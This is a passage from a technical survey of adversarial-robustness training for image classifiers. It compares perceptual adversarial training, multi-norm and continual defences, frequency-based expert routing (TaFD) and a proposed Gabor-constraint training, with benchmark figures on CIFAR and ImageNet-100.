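On ImageNet-100, perceptual training with AlexNet had about the same clean accuracy as L2 training and twice the union accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the version that used the classifier's own activations matched training on the maximum loss in about a quarter of the time. These results are good evidence that much of the weakness comes from the choice of perturbation set used in training.

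The scores are sensitive to the training budget, however. Because Fast-LPA has no projection, some training images exceeded the stated limit of 0.5. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the projection, CIFAR-10 union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the limit to 0.4 without the projection gave 4.9%. The CIFAR-10 limit was also 0.5 for the classifier's own activations but 1.0 for AlexNet. Reducing AlexNet's limit to 0.7, which makes the two more comparable, gave a union accuracy of 16.7%. AlexNet's lead in the table therefore comes from its larger budget and not from a better measure.

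A larger perturbation budget probably also explains why perceptually trained networks resisted StAdv on CIFAR-10 better than networks trained on StAdv did. Doubling the budget in StAdv training raised accuracy against StAdv from 53.9% to 76.1%, well above that of the perceptually trained networks.

### What 32.5% leaves unsolved

Out of 1,000 ImageNet-100 pictures, the best network misclassified 274 without any attack. At least one of the five attacks caused it to misclassify another 401, and it classified the remaining 325 correctly under all five. Under each attack, the network was less accurate than a specialist network trained on that attack, by 3 points for L2, 11 for L-infinity, 14 for StAdv and more than 20 for JPEG and ReColorAdv.

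Perceptual training does well on both questions. The trained classifier has no added component, so gradient-based attacks already use full knowledge of it, and the tests included AutoAttack for the two pixel norms. The five attacks were absent from training, but nearly every image vulnerable to the L2 attack or StAdv was also vulnerable to LPA, which suggests that the perceptual set includes many of the perturbations those two attacks produce. On the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks, perceptual training beat the best L2-trained network by only about one point.

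A classifier that measures LPIPS distance with its own activations could lower its training loss by making those activations react strongly to faint changes, which would shrink the set of allowed perturbations without making the network more robust. This may have happened to some extent, since the ImageNet-100 network withstood LPA far better when its own activations set the limit than when AlexNet's did. But it cannot explain all of the network's robustness, because the same network had the highest union accuracy under five attacks whose limits do not depend on LPIPS.

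Fixing the measure to AlexNet closes that loophole, but an attacker can still exploit changes that AlexNet is insensitive to. Training on a perceptual set also gives little protection inside that set, which this insensitivity does not explain. The CIFAR-10 network trained at an AlexNet distance of 1.0 kept only 9.8% accuracy under LPA at a distance of 0.5. The ten-step training attack may miss most of the perturbations that the full attack finds, or the robustness may not carry over from training images to new ones.

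### Broader training since 2025

Training a network against attacks in one norm gives it limited robustness, even to attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 study of automated robustness testing, compared ten RobustBench models under several norms. It reports that each model's accuracy under its worst norm was on average 23.5 points below its L-infinity accuracy, and that L-infinity-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

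Much recent work tries to make joint training less computationally demanding or better balanced. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes earlier methods that run only one attack at a time, choosing it at random or favouring the attacks that the network currently resists least. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights and reports the best union accuracy so far for L1, L2 and L-infinity in its CIFAR-10 setting. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each picture to one or more specialised subnetworks. Its union accuracy over the same three norms is 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.9% and 37.5% for the better of two rival methods on each dataset. The ImageNet-100 result is not comparable with the 32.5% for perceptual training, because the *Robust CurveMoE* tests include no warping, recolouring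 or other structured attack.

Dai and colleagues start from the assumption that nobody can list all attacks in advance. They train a network on the attacks known at first, for 100 epochs, and fine-tune it for ten epochs whenever a new one appears. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone erodes resistance to the old ones. To limit this, they keep their penalty on movement of the class scores during fine-tuning as well:

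R = average over pictures of { the maximum over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ },

where h(x) is the list of class scores. With this penalty in both stages, union accuracy over L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv was 5.48% higher than without it. Their experiments cover twelve attack types, nine of them without a pixel norm, and they measure resistance to a new attack before the network has trained on it. Their method still depends on someone discovering the attack, and the network is exposed until the fine-tuning is finished.

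### Sorting attacks by frequency

Threat-aware frequency decoupling is the most direct attempt to combine pixel and structured attacks. Xie, He and Fang (2026) argue in *TaFD* that resisting small pixel changes and resisting colour changes place conflicting requirements on the gradient of the loss.

A classifier can tell classes apart only if its loss changes at some given rate along a direction u in the space of images. It ignores small colour changes only if the loss stays constant along every colour direction. If u lies at 30 degrees to the space of colour directions, only half its length is perpendicular to them. The shortest gradient that meets both conditions is then twice as long as the shortest that meets only the first, so a tiny L2 perturbation of the same size can raise the loss twice as much. This argument covers only very small changes and complete indifference to colour, and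 it does not formally apply to the L-infinity norm. How much the effect matters in practice depends on the colour attack. Laidlaw and Feizi's pixel-trained CIFAR-10 network resisted ReColorAdv quite well.

TaFD avoids the conflict by using different parts of the network for different attacks. During training, it groups the known attacks by their frequency content and trains a small classifier to predict which group an attack belongs to. At several points in the main network, each group has its own set of filters, called an expert, and its own selection of frequencies. For each input image, the network uses the expert for the group that the small classifier predicts.

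Xie and colleagues tested two architectures, ResNet-34 and the partly transformer-based MobileViT-XS, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet whose images they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. The seven attacks were L-infinity at 8/255, L2 at 0.5 and five colour attacks. The table gives results for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues trained RAMP, a method for training on several norms, on the same seven attacks. ACE changes colours with an adjustable filter.

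| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | ACE | ReColorAdv | Average of seven | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 73.5% | 7.3% | 24.3% | 30.3% | 16.7% | 25.6% | 7.3% |
| RAMP | 51.3% | 25.5% | 36.7% | 2.9% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| TaFD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 37.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% | 13.6% |

TaFD had the best average in five of the six combinations of data set and architecture. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-34 it came second, with 12.2% against 14.1%. Five of the seven attacks change colours, so the average favours networks that resist recolouring, but TaFD still leads in the table if pixel and colour attacks count equally (29.5% against 22.7% for the average loss). Xie and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but TaFD's can be no higher than 13.6% in this test, because that is its lowest score on a single attack.

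The separate experts seem to matter more than the frequency processing. Experts without frequency processing averaged 29.4%, compared with 26.0% for frequency processing without separate experts.

Xie and colleagues attacked TaFD using knowledge of how it works. Choosing a single expert is all-or-nothing and provides no useful gradient, so their attacks used a smooth substitute. They also added a term to the loss that pushes the small classifier towards a wrong guess. For L-infinity and ReColorAdv, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to almost zero, but the main network's accuracy did not fall under any of the seven attacks. They attribute this partly to interference between the goals of fooling the classifier and fooling the main network, which makes the altered image less effective.

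If so, the test is weaker than it looks, because an attack that does worse than the ordinary one gives little information about the defence. A stronger test would, for each expert, steer the picture towards that expert and search for a change that makes the expert misclassify it. The five colour attacks also used the same ten-step settings in testing as in training, and Xie and colleagues list no gradient-free pixel attack among their tests.

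TaFD has not been tested on attacks outside its training. The training data included a version of every picture for each attack in the test. A second experiment added StAdv and GPGD, an attack that searches among natural-looking pictures, to both training and testing. With six groups for seven attacks, nearly every attack had its own expert. A new attack, or a mixture of two known ones, would go to an expert trained for something else. An attack's frequency content can also change with the network it targets, since PGD perturbations shift towards low frequencies as networks become more robust.

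### Training on the Gabor constraint

Kouni and colleagues' Gabor attack would be a useful test for TaFD, because it favours middle frequencies and is absent from the training list. Kouni and colleagues also propose using its ellipsoid for training:

minimise over θ the average of { the maximum over δ with δᵀMδ ≤ ε² of L(θ, x + δ, y) }.

They leave training on structured attacks to future work and report no network trained this way. The matrix M is the same for every picture, so a developer could compute its inverse once and reuse it throughout training. Maiya and colleagues' networks learned to resist low-frequency perturbations by training on them, which gives some reason to expect that Gabor training would work against the Gabor attack. It is harder to predict whether it would also help against warping or recolouring. Developers would also need to choose the perturbation budget carefully,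 because pictures along the ellipsoid's longest directions could be ones that people would label differently.
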